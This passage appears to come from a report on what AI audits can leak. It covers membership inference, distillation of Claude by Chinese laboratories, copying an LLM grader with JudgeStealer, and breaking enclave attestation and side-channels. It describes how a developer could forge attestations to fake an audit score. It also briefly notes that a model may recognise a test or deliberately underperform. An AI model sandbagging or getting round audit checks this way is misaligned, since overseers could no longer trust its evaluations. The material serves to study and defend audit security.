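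The limit is lower if the rival doesn't need the exact weights, because some different sets of weights give identical answers, as with the neuron whose input weights double while its output weights halve. For a network with 100,480 weights and 128 neurons, allowing for this rescaling removes only about 0.1% of the key.

The starting point matters much more. Suppose the developer made the model by adding 1 million new 16-bit parameters to a public one. A rival who knows the public model needs only the additions, which hold at most 16 million bits, 1/2,000 as many as the whole model. A rival who only wants a model with similar skills doesn't need the weights at all.

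### Why small secrets are still at risk

The same counting of bits gives almost no assurance that a small secret is safe, as with a model's width. If the developer used one of eight training methods, identifying which one takes at most 3 bits, and a single audit releases far more than that.

A secret can leak only if the verdicts depend on it. Suppose a rival has trained small models by two methods and found that models trained by one method pass a certain kind of question 60% of the time, while models trained by the other pass 40% of the time. If a large model behaves the same way, 65 independent verdicts are enough to tell which method its developer used, with about a 5% chance of error. Limiting an audit to a few hundred answers would therefore not protect such a secret, so a developer worried about it needs to check what kinds of question the suite contains.

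A network's behaviour also appears to reveal its design. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered the number of layers and the number of neurons in each, as well as the weights. They guessed the number of neurons in a layer and tried to recover the weights of the next layer. If the guess was too high, each recovered list of weights ended in zeros, one zero for each extra neuron.

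This attack needs the network's exact scores, so it doesn't apply directly to an audit that releases only verdicts. Shen and colleagues mention that Carlini's group suggested an attacker who sees only labels could count the distinct neurons found in each layer, but this idea had not been tested end to end on a deep network.

### Was this item in the training data?

Membership inference means trying to determine from a model's behaviour whether the developer trained it on a particular item, such as a photograph or document. The answer contains at most one bit of information. Items in the training data are called members, and all others non-members.

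Early attacks used a model's probabilities to infer whether an item was in its training data, since a model tends to be more confident about items it has already seen. In 2021 Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that labels alone are enough to do this for ordinary classifiers. The attacker makes small changes to an item, such as shifting an image or adding noise, and counts how often the label stays the same. Training tends to leave the items it used farther from the boundary between labels, so it takes larger changes to alter their labels. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) says the method works as well on classifiers as attacks that use probabilities.

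Suppose an attacker makes 20 altered copies of each of two photographs and has the model label them. The model gives the original label to 19 copies of the first photograph and 12 copies of the second. The attacker would guess that the first photograph was in the training data. To choose a cut-off, the attacker can train a similar model on known data and compare how often its labels stay the same for photographs that were in that data and photographs that were not.

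Auditors often test whether a classifier is robust, which means that small changes to an image don't alter its label. If the developer trained on some of the auditor's images and the audit releases a verdict for each altered copy, the auditor may be able to tell which images were used in training, because the robustness test collects exactly the information this attack needs. Unlike the recovery of weights, the attack can work in an audit with a fixed test suite.

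### Results for language models

The method works much less well on language models. He and colleagues gave a model the beginning of a text, altered it by swapping words, replacing words or translating it into another language and back, and compared the model's continuations with the real one. On Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose training data are public, this was no better than guessing, probably because a language model sees most texts only once or a few times in training and learns too little from each one to make its continuation noticeably more stable.

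They then designed a better attack that also uses only the model's text. For each token in a passage, the attacker gives the model the text before it, lets the model produce the next token, and measures how close in meaning that token is to the real one. The attacker uses an open model, whose probabilities are visible, to learn how to convert this closeness into an estimated probability for the real token. If the real tokens seem unusually probable, the attacker guesses that the passage was in the training data.

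Researchers usually measure such attacks by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. The new attack scored 0.64, close to the 0.66 scored by the best attack that used probabilities. At a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of non-members, the new attack identified 4.9% of members.

### The dispute over test sets

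Much of this apparent success may come from the test set. He et al. obtained these figures on WikiMIA, whose members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and whose non-members date from after 2023. The two groups differ in subject and style, so an attack could tell them apart without detecting whether the model was trained on them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, cite an experiment by Das and colleagues in which a simple classifier counted the words in each WikiMIA article, without using a language model. It identified 94.7% of the members at a false-alarm rate of 5%, far better than any real attack on the same articles. The problem also occurs with audio. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, an attack on a model had an AUC of 0.938, while a test that used only the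 sound of the recordings had an AUC of 0.998.

He and colleagues also used a second test set, MIMIR, whose designers had removed non-members that overlap heavily with the training data, which makes the remaining non-members unusual. Wang and colleagues report that on some parts of MIMIR, a classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of up to 0.86.

Wang and colleagues built a fairer test using the order of a model's training data. Because the developer shuffles the texts before training, earlier texts should be much like later ones. The researchers took a version of the model saved partway through training and treated the texts already used as members and the later ones as non-members. Classifiers given only the text scored about 0.5, which is chance, as they should if the two groups are alike. The researchers then ran six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion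 parameters, and none did significantly better than chance.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found somewhat more in *OLMo-Detect*. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published the training data from every stage. They matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. A classifier given only the text again scored 0.50. The best of 15 attacks that need no known examples and the best of three that do each averaged 0.68.

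| Study | What the attack sees | Members compared with non-members | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, older methods | Text | Wikipedia before 2017 and after 2023 | 0.49–0.51 |
| He and colleagues, new method | Text | Same | 0.64 |
| He and colleagues, for comparison | Probabilities | Same | 0.50–0.66 |
| Wang and colleagues | Probabilities or more | Texts before and after one moment in training | 0.49–0.51 |
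| Shi and colleagues | Probabilities | Texts matched by vocabulary, date and quality | 0.68 at best |

The results of the two fairer tests differ less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues studied only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model reads huge amounts of general text. In the OLMo test, the best attack that used no known examples scored 0.59 on texts from that stage and 0.78 on texts from a later stage that included carefully selected mathematics. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of text, since mathematics problems were much easier to detect than anything else. The attack, one of the simplest, compares how predictable a text is to the model with how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink it.

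When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, the AUC changed by up to 0.42, more than twice the gap between the best fair result and chance. An auditor can therefore learn almost nothing about the model from a score on a carelessly built test set.

Wang and colleagues mention stronger attacks by Hayes and colleagues (2026) that succeeded even on pre-training data, but the attacker first had to train many similar models from scratch. A state or a large competitor might be able to afford that, but an ordinary auditor could not.

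### What an auditor could learn about training data

With ordinary access to a language model, an auditor can learn very little about any one document. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer trained on a certain article, and the new attack by He and colleagues flags it. If the WikiMIA figures were reliable, the chance would rise to

0.1 × 0.049 / (0.1 × 0.049 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.35

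The article would still probably not be in the training data, and the attack would have missed 95% of the articles that were in it. If the attack does no better than chance, as the fairer test of pre-training data suggests, the probability stays at 10%.

The auditor can learn more about a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive. At an AUC of 0.68, if the scores follow a bell curve, members score on average about 0.66 standard deviations higher than non-members. This is too little to classify a single article reliably. But if the auditor compares 100 articles from the archive with 100 that can't have been in the model's training data, the difference between the two averages will typically be almost five times its standard error. A rival could use the same method to find out which collections the developer used to build the model.

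This works only if the auditor can find 100 articles that are comparable in every other way. If they are newer or come from another newspaper, the average will differ even if the model has seen none of the articles, and using more articles will only make the auditor more confident in a wrong answer. A developer that knows its training data can check the conclusion, but an outsider usually can't.

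*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) tries to work out, from a model's written answers alone, whether its training data included material about a particular person or organisation. This is a broader question than whether the data included a particular text, and the paper argues that it is closer to what people worry about in privacy and copyright disputes.

### Checking for leaked test questions

An auditor who suspects that a developer trained on the test questions faces the same problem. Looking for evidence in the model's behaviour is membership inference, because the auditor is trying to tell whether the test questions were in the training data. This is true whether the auditor measures the probability the model assigns to each question, asks it to complete a question from the first half, or compares its scores on old and new questions.

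GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on the rebuilt version of a public hacking test than on the original, but this doesn't prove that the old questions had leaked. The new tasks differ from the old ones in age and perhaps in difficulty, so treating the lower score as proof would repeat the mistake of WikiMIA.

In the attacks on OLMo 2, the problems that were easiest to detect came from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school mathematics questions. This is encouraging for checks on mathematics tests, but the attacks used the model's probabilities. An auditor who sees only whether each answer is right or wrong has much less information.

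Searching the training data directly requires no inference. Shi and colleagues did this to make sure that their non-member texts were not in the training data. They broke each text into overlapping runs of 13 tokens and rejected the text if 20% or more of the runs also appeared in the training data. An enclave could run the same search on a developer's private data and an auditor's private questions, and release only the number of matches. The search would miss reworded questions, and the developer would have to prove that it had supplied all of its training data.

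Either kind of check can expose the developer's methods. A result for each question would show which public collections the developer had trained on, and a rival might copy that choice. A single result for the whole test suite reveals less and is usually enough to decide whether to trust the score.

An auditor who plants invented facts to detect leaks can avoid the dispute over test sets by choosing at random which ones to use. Suppose the auditor writes 200 prompts, each containing a different invented fact, uses a random half of them in an audit and keeps the other half secret. When the developer releases its next model, the auditor asks it a four-option multiple-choice question about each fact. A model that has never seen the prompts should get about 25% right in both halves. If it gets 45% right in the half used in the audit and 25% in the other, the gap is about three times its standard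 error. Chance rarely produces a gap that large, and because the auditor split the prompts at random, neither their age nor their style can explain it.

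## Copying a model's skills from its transcripts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of training their own models on answers from its model, Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The laboratories collected prompts and written answers, which an auditor also receives in an ordinary test under structured access. They had no access to Claude's weights and, unlike the researchers who measured the hidden size of OpenAI's models, did not need log-probabilities.

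### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that resell it, according to Anthropic. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those from unrelated customers. MiniMax made about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek less than 1%.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Skills it sought |
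|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming over many steps, using and coordinating software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, understanding images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against written criteria, rewording replies on politically sensitive subjects |

Anthropic did not divide the exchanges by skill. It traced the campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Some of Moonshot's account data matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic discovered its campaign. It switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

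Larger campaigns followed. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had named seven laboratories. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report, says one Alibaba operation involved 151 million exchanges aimed at Claude's reasoning. One campaign used a model from Anthropic's strongest classes, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

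The same month, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they said six named companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024.

When TechInformed covered the February accusation, none of the three laboratories had responded publicly. China's Ministry of Commerce later rejected a US accusation that Moonshot had copied American models to build Kimi K3, released in July. The ministry also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) gives that argument some support, citing a newspaper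 report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used a Moonshot model to generate early training data. Critics also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

It is much less clear how much the copying helped. Anthropic attributes the laboratories' rapid progress "in significant part" to skills taken from American models, and the agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it supports export controls on advanced chips and cites the campaigns as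 a reason to keep them. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions.

To measure the benefit, a laboratory would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers. Nobody has published such a comparison for these campaigns, but researchers have done similar experiments on a small scale.

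### What a transcript adds to a verdict

To distil a model, the teacher, from its text, a rival gives one of the prompts to its own model, the student. It then adjusts the student's weights to make each token of the teacher's answer more probable. After many adjustments, the student tends to answer new prompts as the teacher would. The two models can have completely different designs because the rival uses only the teacher's text. Training on text alone worked well in the mathematics experiment by Nie and colleagues.

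Suppose an audit asks a model to repair a program that crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe. A rival who sees only the verdict that the model succeeded learns only that such a repair is possible. The transcript also shows the model reading the error message, searching the code, making a wrong guess, running the tests and correcting its repair. A student model trained on the transcript can learn to choose and use tools, recover from mistakes and explain things in the audited model's style.

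A rival can also use the model it is copying as a grader. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude score answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to favor the ones that score well. Laboratories also used Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks. A rival could also train its model on the tasks in an auditor's transcript.

A rival can obtain some of a model's reasoning even when the developer hides it. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. OpenAI told US lawmakers that Chinese companies had since moved beyond collecting reasoning. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI described multi-stage processes that combine generated data, large-scale cleaning and further training on preferred answers.

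### How few examples are enough

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) taught a model to reason at length using only 1,000 examples. They started with 59,029 questions, most of them in mathematics, and collected reasoning and answers from a Google Gemini model. They removed faulty examples and any questions that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest, they chose 1,000 questions across 50 fields, favouring those on which Gemini had reasoned longest. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download, on these examples for 26 minutes using 16 graphics chips.

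The table compares the result with other models of the same size. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 questions, MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Model | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | Gemini | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
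| s1.1 | DeepSeek R1 | 1,000 | 56.7% | 94.4% | 60.6% |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ | 17,000 | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| R1-distill | DeepSeek R1 | 800,000 | 58.3% or 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

The s1 model answered seven more AIME questions correctly than the model it started from. Adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop made it think longer and answer two more correctly. Muennighoff and colleagues had removed training questions that shared a run of eight words or word fragments with the tests, so simple memorisation is unlikely to explain the gains.

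The choice of examples mattered a great deal. Training on a random 1,000 from the pool gave an AIME score of only 36.7%. Training on all 59,029 gave 53.3%, one question more than the selected 1,000, and took 394 chip-hours instead of 7. With so few questions, the margin of error on that difference runs from −13 to +20 points, so it's unclear whether the extra data helped. Only about 54% of the selected answers were correct, so the student seems to have learned mainly from how Gemini worked through problems.

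Other researchers have used even fewer examples. LIMO, a model that Muennighoff and colleagues include for comparison, scored 56.3% on AIME 2024 after training on 817 examples. *SCALE* (2025) used 800 to train four models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. It kept only examples whose final answers matched the reference answers, a stricter rule than s1's.

DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller than MiniMax's, but it collected 150 times as many exchanges as s1 had examples, so its size alone is no reason to think it achieved little.

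### Teaching a skill or drawing one out

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their 1,000 examples taught the student very little and instead "activated" an ability it already had. Its earlier training, on trillions of tokens, probably included a great deal of reasoning.

The comparison with R1-distill supports this view. DeepSeek trained R1-distill on 800 times as many examples as were used for s1.1. Muennighoff and colleagues list two AIME 2024 scores for it, 72.6% and 58.3%, and only the higher one is far above s1.1's. On AIME 2025, R1-distill scored 49.6% and s1.1 scored 50.0%. If the students had been learning to reason from scratch, the extra examples should have made a much bigger difference, although they may have improved skills that these tests don't measure.

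The base model must also already have the ability for the transcripts to draw it out. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) reports that the gains vary widely between base models. Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer don't consistently benefit from long reasoning and do better with shorter examples.

But the choice of teacher also mattered. The s1 and s1.1 models were trained on the same 1,000 questions, s1 with reasoning from Gemini and s1.1 with reasoning from DeepSeek R1. On AIME 2025, s1 scored 26.7% and s1.1 scored 50.0%. If the examples had only activated an existing ability, the choice of teacher should have mattered less. R1's reasoning may have taught the student something new, or it may just have been better at bringing out what the student already knew.

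A more direct test would be to ask the untrained student each question several hundred times. If it sometimes finds the solution, training has made a rare success common, but if it never does, training has probably added something. Muennighoff and colleagues ran a similar test, taking the most common of up to 64 answers from the untrained model, which still did worse than s1. That leaves the question open, because a correct answer can appear among the 64 without being the most common.

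A leaked transcript is therefore most useful to a rival that already has a strong model. A state with a good open-weight model might need only a few hundred examples to improve the model's performance on long hacking tasks, if the model already knows the individual techniques. This extrapolates from s1, which covered mainly mathematics and science. A transcript that reveals a previously unknown flaw in widely used software is more dangerous, because the rival's staff could learn about the flaw just by reading it.

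### Copying a grader from its scores

Companies increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied this skill from four large models. They showed each model a question and an answer, and it returned a score from 1 to 10. Each question had answers from three different models. A model that scored two answers 9 and 6 would presumably choose the first in a direct comparison, so the researchers could turn the scores into comparisons and rankings without further queries. When they checked this assumption, scores and direct comparisons agreed about 89% of the time.

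The method, JudgeStealer, also chooses questions that are unlike those already used, that leave the copy uncertain, or that expose a bias, such as a preference for padded answers. The table shows how often a 1.7-billion-parameter copy agreed with each victim on one of the two datasets.

| Victim | Same score | Within one point | Same choice between two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
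| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 67.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.3% | 64.0% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 73.3% | 87.0% |

The copies are far from exact. If scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, random guesses would come within one point 28% of the time. For GPT-5.4, a simpler method that picked questions at random came within one point 38.4% of the time and matched 42.3% of choices between two answers, so JudgeStealer was a clear improvement. The main results compare JudgeStealer with other copying methods but not with the small model before training, so they don't show how much of the grading skill came from the victim.

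About 300 queries were enough for a copy to score within one point of GPT-5.4 roughly half the time and to match more than 70% of its choices. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, so 300 scores carry at most about 1,000 bits. An audit that releases a score for each answer could therefore let a rival who also has the answers copy part of the grader's skill.

Copying a model's skills from its transcripts is mainly a danger to the auditor, whose grader may be secret. A developer that copied the grader could train its next model to score well on the copy, which would make later audit scores less informative. Releasing only the total score would prevent this.

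On the other dataset, the copy's agreement on choices between two answers rose from 77% to 88% when GPT-5.4 also explained its scores. A third model wrote the explanations for the comparisons and rankings, so some of the gain may have come from that model.

Sun and colleagues also tested three defences. A detector for unusual patterns of queries did not flag the attack. The second defence, training the victim to give answers that are harder to learn from, lowered the copies' accuracy by at most 1.5 points. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the victim's choice of words, was easy to detect in the victim's text but had disappeared from the copies' text.

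### How much text an audit releases

The s1 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, the only measured figure in the table. The others are rough estimates that assume 500 tokens for a short answer, 1,000 for an exchange with Claude, and 2,000 steps of 500 tokens each for a long agent run.

| Source | Tokens | Compared with s1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 multiple-choice letters | 500 (estimate) | 0.01% |
| 500 short answers | 250,000 (estimate) | 5% |
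| 1,000 s1 examples | 4.7 million | 100% |
| 12 long agent runs | 12 million (estimate) | 2.6 times |
| DeepSeek's campaign | 150 million (estimate) | 32 times |
| MiniMax's campaign | 13 billion (estimate) | 2,800 times |

By these estimates, 500 short answers would be of little use for copying. If the audit also released the model's reasoning, at the average length of an s1 example, the 500 questions would yield about 2.4 million tokens, half as many as s1 used.

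Twelve agent runs would yield more text than s1's training set but far less variety. If all twelve attack the same simulated network, as in AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, a student model might learn to attack that network rather than networks in general. A full audit would usually include other tasks, though. The auditor may also do some of the rival's work of selecting training examples. Muennighoff and colleagues kept questions that weaker models couldn't solve, and an auditor looking for dangerous abilities has reason to choose tasks the same way.

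A rival can buy far more ordinary answers from a model on sale than any audit would release, or buy records of other customers' conversations with it. Uren describes resellers in China that charge 70–90% less than the official price for Claude, partly because they sell their customers' conversations to model makers. An audit transcript is more useful to a rival when it contains something that customers can't get. AISI tested Astra with its safeguards off, so transcripts of those runs would show skills that the safeguards on the public version are meant to block. Transcripts of a test in which the model mostly refuses harmful requests would help a rival train its own model to refuse, but would be of little other use.

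### Safeguards and what they cost the auditor

Grading the answers inside the enclave and releasing only the score gives the best protection against copying. AVERI instead read Gemini's answers itself, which let it check its own grading. An auditor who sees only a total can miss serious mistakes, such as the unreadable answers that lowered the Cambridge prototype's score. The auditor can reduce this risk by first trying the grader on a public model and having the enclave count the answers the grader couldn't read. Neither step would catch a strange answer that nobody anticipated.

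The enclave could also release a random sample of answers. If the auditor reads 60 short answers and finds no grading mistakes, the grader's error rate is probably below 5%, and only about 30,000 tokens have left the enclave, less than 1% of what s1 used. But if the grader is wrong about one answer in 500, a sample of 60 will miss the problem almost nine times out of ten. The enclave has to pick the sample, because a developer could leave out the embarrassing answers. Sampling also gives much less protection for agent tasks, where a single run could contain a million tokens.

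Releasing only the beginning of each transcript may not do much to prevent copying. In one experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues cut their training examples off at 4,096 tokens, which shortened 74% of them. The student's AIME score fell from 50.0% to 30.0%, but its scores on the other two tests fell by a point or less. The auditor would lose the end of each long transcript, where the answer usually is.

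A summary omits the model's exact words and most of its reasoning, so it makes poor training material. It can still reveal a valuable idea, such as how an agent got past a network's defences. The auditor would also have to trust whoever wrote the summary, and a language model might leave out a detail that would have changed the auditor's mind.

Withholding a model's reasoning denies copiers the material that made s1 work. But an auditor who never sees the reasoning may miss signs that the model recognised the test or deliberately did badly. METR read some of GPT-5's reasoning that it then left out of what it published. A developer could similarly let the auditor read the reasoning but not publish it, so that only the auditor could use it to copy the model's skills.

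Contracts restrict the auditor the least, because they can allow full access while forbidding anyone to train on the transcripts or pass them on. They are weak protection against a stranger using a false name. Anthropic's terms already prohibited what the three laboratories did. An auditor is easier to hold to a contract, because the developer knows who the auditor is and the auditor would lose its business if it cheated. A contract can't stop a thief from breaking into the auditor's computers, but the auditor could avoid keeping copies by reading the transcripts in a secure room at the developer's offices.

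One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 12 hours to read the 500 short answers and 600 hours to read the twelve agent runs, assuming three words to every four tokens. Auditors will therefore need software to search long transcripts. That software could run inside the enclave and show them only the passages it flags, but it would miss any kind of problem they hadn't thought to look for.

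The three US agencies advise AI companies to subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers, a defence against distillation that would ruin an audit. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts that concentrate on a few skills, and an auditor's test can look much the same. If a developer's system flagged the auditor as a copier, the auditor would unknowingly grade altered answers. No public report describes this happening, but an auditor using structured access should get a written assurance that the developer has turned such measures off. An enclave could prove they are off by attesting to the model and the code that produced the answers, but the auditor can't arrange that alone. Zhou and colleagues reviewed cryptographic and hardware protections against a provider and found that none work without the provider's cooperation.

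## What enclave hardware and network traffic give away

An enclave's attestation can be trusted only if the keys inside its processor stay secret. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company announced that they had extracted such keys from fully updated Intel servers. The attack, described in *TEE.fail*, required physical access to the machine, control of its operating system and less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

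### What the attackers obtained

Server enclaves encrypt a piece of data the same way every time they store it in the same place. Someone who watches the encrypted traffic between processor and memory can therefore recognise repeated data, and Chuang and colleagues used the repetitions to work out secret keys. Enclaves in older personal computers didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and servers may need a terabyte.

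One of the stolen keys certifies an Intel machine's attestations, so whoever holds it can sign an attestation for any program on any computer, even one without an enclave. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the group forged an attestation with nonsensical software fingerprints that passed at Intel's highest trust level. The group also took signing keys from inside an AMD enclave, and obtained a blockchain network's master key without using the stolen attestation key. Protecting attestation keys better would therefore not make an enclave's other secrets safe.

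NVIDIA's protected mode needs an enclave on the main processor to hold the code and data before they reach the graphics chip (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). Forging Intel's attestations therefore let Chuang and colleagues defeat this mode too. They ran programs with no protection while presenting a valid NVIDIA attestation from a different computer.

Intel and AMD answered that their enclaves are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research applies to three recent generations of server processors, and Intel told the researchers that no update could change how those chips encrypt memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that enclaves are supposed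 to protect against physical access. The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company's guards and mainly fears hackers, but it's little help to a developer and an auditor who want an enclave because neither trusts the other with the machine.

Some attacks don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack in which a dishonest host interferes with an AMD server's protections as they start up. The attack worked every time the researchers tried it, and it lets the host read and change the enclave's memory and forge its attestations.

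### Who hosts the machine

The damage from a broken enclave depends on who has the machine. A developer that hosts the audit on its own cloud, as Google did in the Gemini pilot, already has the weights, but breaking the enclave could give it the auditor's questions and grading code. It could also use a stolen attestation key to sign a good score for a test that never took place, which would defeat the purpose of a system like Attestable Audits.

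If the auditor hosts the machine, the developer has to upload its weights to a computer it can't inspect. The developer uploads them only after checking the attestation, but an auditor who forged one could trick the developer into sending the weights to an ordinary server. Limits on the size of a verdict would then not protect the weights, because the auditor would already have them.

| Host | What it has already | What it could gain by breaking the enclave |
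|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights and model code | Questions, grading code, the power to forge a verdict |
| Auditor | Questions and grading code | Weights and model code |
| Independent cloud company | Neither side's secrets | Both sides' secrets |
| Rival state that is also the auditor | Questions and grading code | Weights and model code, with plenty of time and money for the attack |

An independent host removes the conflict of interest but adds people who could be bribed or coerced. Battering RAM is a related attack on an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers who developed it named rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians and law enforcement as possible attackers. They also warned that someone could tamper with memory modules in the factory or during shipping.

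Even a well-guarded machine may not be enough for audits between states. Gloria Z points out that anyone able to certify a chip's key could produce valid attestations without having the chip. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so a Chinese developer would have to believe that the US government could not obtain that ability from any of them.

For an ordinary commercial audit, it seems best for the developer to do the hosting, because it can't recall leaked weights, whereas the auditor can write new questions, at some expense, if the old ones leak. The auditor can reduce its own risk by using each set of questions only once.

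### Reading prompts from memory accesses

A host can also recover text from a prompt without breaking the encryption. Before a language model processes a prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens by looking up pieces of it in a table. The enclave encrypts the table, but the host can see which parts of memory the tokenizer reads. The table stays in the same place while the server runs, so a host that has learned its layout can match each read to a piece of text.

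*OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called TDXRay that reconstructed prompts this way from an Intel enclave. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) applies the same idea to the step that turns a model's tokens back into text. Its attack reconstructed answers from chat, medical and programming models on a laptop and a desktop computer without enclaves, where the observer was another program on the same machine.

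A model can leak text if its software skips inactive neurons. In some models, most neurons are inactive for any given token, and the software saves time by not reading their weights. The host can see which weights the software reads, and this pattern depends on the text. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) recovered both prompts and answers from an Intel enclave by monitoring 100 neurons, less than 0.03% of the total. The monitoring slowed the model by 3.7–7.2%, which a user might not notice.

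The attack needs a copy of the model's weights, or at least those of the public model the developer started from. When the private version had extra trained parameters that the attacker didn't know, watching 400 neurons was enough for the attack to work. The need for weights is a serious obstacle to someone spying on a stranger's secret model, but a developer that hosts an audit of its own model already has them and could use the attack to read the auditor's questions. The experiment used a processor without a graphics chip and software designed to skip inactive neurons, so the result doesn't apply directly to an ordinary model on an H100.

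A host with physical access may be able to recover prompts without watching memory. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reconstructed prompts from the electromagnetic signal of a small device running a model. The reconstructions often had the right meaning in different words. The paper's example prompts all ask the model to say "hello" followed by one other word, which makes them much easier to reconstruct than an auditor's long and varied questions.

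### Timing and network traffic

Under structured access, the auditor's questions and the model's answers cross a network, where an internet provider or a government can watch the encrypted traffic. Many services send an answer a few tokens at a time. Packet sizes then reflect the lengths of the words, and the time between packets reflects how quickly the model produced each part.

Microsoft researchers used these signals in Whisper Leak, an attack they published in November 2025. They trained classifiers to recognise conversations about one sensitive topic, such as money laundering. The attack worked on most of the 28 models they tested. In a harder test, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic, the classifiers for many models produced no false positives but found only 5–20% of the target conversations.

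Such an observer may learn the subject of the auditor's questions without recovering the questions themselves. If an institute known for its cyber tests suddenly sends hundreds of prompts about viruses that infect people, the observer learns something about which test the institute chose, and perhaps about what it fears the model can do.

Cloud customers can also spy on each other. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) rented or set up servers on which two users had separate graphics chips but shared the main memory. When one user's model was writing an answer, its data traffic slightly slowed the other user's memory reads. The duration of the slowdown showed how long the answer was and, because refusals are often short, suggested whether the model had refused.

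| Signal | Setting | What the attack recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer's memory accesses | Intel enclave, hostile host | Prompts | Over 90% similarity to the original text |
| Reads of active neurons' weights | Intel enclave, hostile host with the base model's weights | Prompts and answers | Over 0.95 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences from 0 to 1 |
| Electromagnetic signal | Small device, attacker nearby | Meaning of prompts | Average similarity of 0.82 over 1,024 prompts, where 1 is the maximum |
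| Packet size and timing | 28 commercial models, observer on the network | Topic of a conversation | Often above 98% on a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases |
| Delays in shared memory | Ordinary servers, attacker on another graphics chip | Length of answers | Rank correlation of 0.99 |
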